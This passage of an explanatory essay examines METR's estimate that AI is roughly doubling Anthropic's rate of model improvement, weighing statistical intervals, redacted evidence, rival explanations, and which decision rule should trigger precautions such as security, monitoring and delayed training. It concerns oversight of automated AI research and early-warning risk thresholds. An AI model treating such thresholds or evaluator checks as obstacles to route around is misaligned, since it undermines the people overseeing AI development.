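Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and Naam found slower growth on OpenAI's internal research tasks than benchmark trends implied.

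If we treat the 95% interval as a rough probability distribution, the true speed-up has about a 40% chance of being above 2. But the threshold concerns the speed-up that AI causes, and METR attributes only about 80% of the extra speed to AI. On that estimate, the total speed-up would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to account for a doubling, which has about a 20% chance. If the chance is 40%, a precaution is worthwhile when a false alarm is less than two thirds as harmful as a miss. If the chance is 20%, a false alarm has to be less than a quarter as harmful.

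Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

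That is a reasonable defence of keeping research methods secret, but a weaker one of telling the public "not yet by a factor of 2" when the private estimate was just under two, since a single number reveals little about how to train a model. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

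### A single jump or a steeper line?

An average speed-up over one year can come from steadily faster progress or from one unusually good model. Suppose an index that used to rise by 15 points a year rises by 28.5, or 1.9 times as much. If 4 of those points came from a single jump, the remaining 24.5 are 1.63 times the old yearly rise. The jump would still be real progress, but we shouldn't expect one like it every year.

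Anthropic's Mythos models are the most likely source of such a jump. In May, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use. Anthropic couldn't keep increasing computing power at that rate. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

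As Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models that METR included don't fit that account. But dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

Finding out which account is right will take time, because in the example above they differ by only two points after another six months. dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models differ by almost as much, 1.6 to 1.7 points, from public models with the same dates, which may be versions of the same models.

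A third explanation accepts the steeper line but attributes less of the change to AI. nostalgebraist makes this case in a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning, but later.

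According to Rodriguez's summary, METR replies that one-off causes may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This answers explanations such as a burst of hiring or a new collection of data. It is less convincing against nostalgebraist's argument, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models are still improving quickly, but AI's contribution is further below a doubling than METR thinks.

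### What should a result this close trigger?

The same interval can support opposite decisions, depending on the rule. If the rule required Anthropic to act only once evaluators were confident that the speed-up exceeded 2, it could wait, because the lower limit is 1.5. If the rule required Anthropic to act unless they were confident that the speed-up was below 2, it should already have acted, because the upper limit is 2.8. With an interval of the same relative width, the second rule would require action once the estimate passed about 1.4.

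The second rule is better for the precautions that Anthropic had promised by the time it reached the threshold. Stronger security and monitoring are useful even if the true figure is 1.7, and they take time to build. The measurement also comes late, because evaluators can score a model only after the company has trained it. A long halt to development would be a much greater sacrifice, and a 20–40% chance of having crossed the line might not justify one without further evidence of danger.

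On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and basing the decision on the trend gives the company more time to prepare.

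According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic then announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January, to improve security and alignment. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The newsletter objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. It also points out that on 26 October, before declaring the threshold met, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the declaration can't have caused it.

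The objection is fair, but an evaluator with the kind of access METR had could confirm when training started and whether researchers kept to the 14 days, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.
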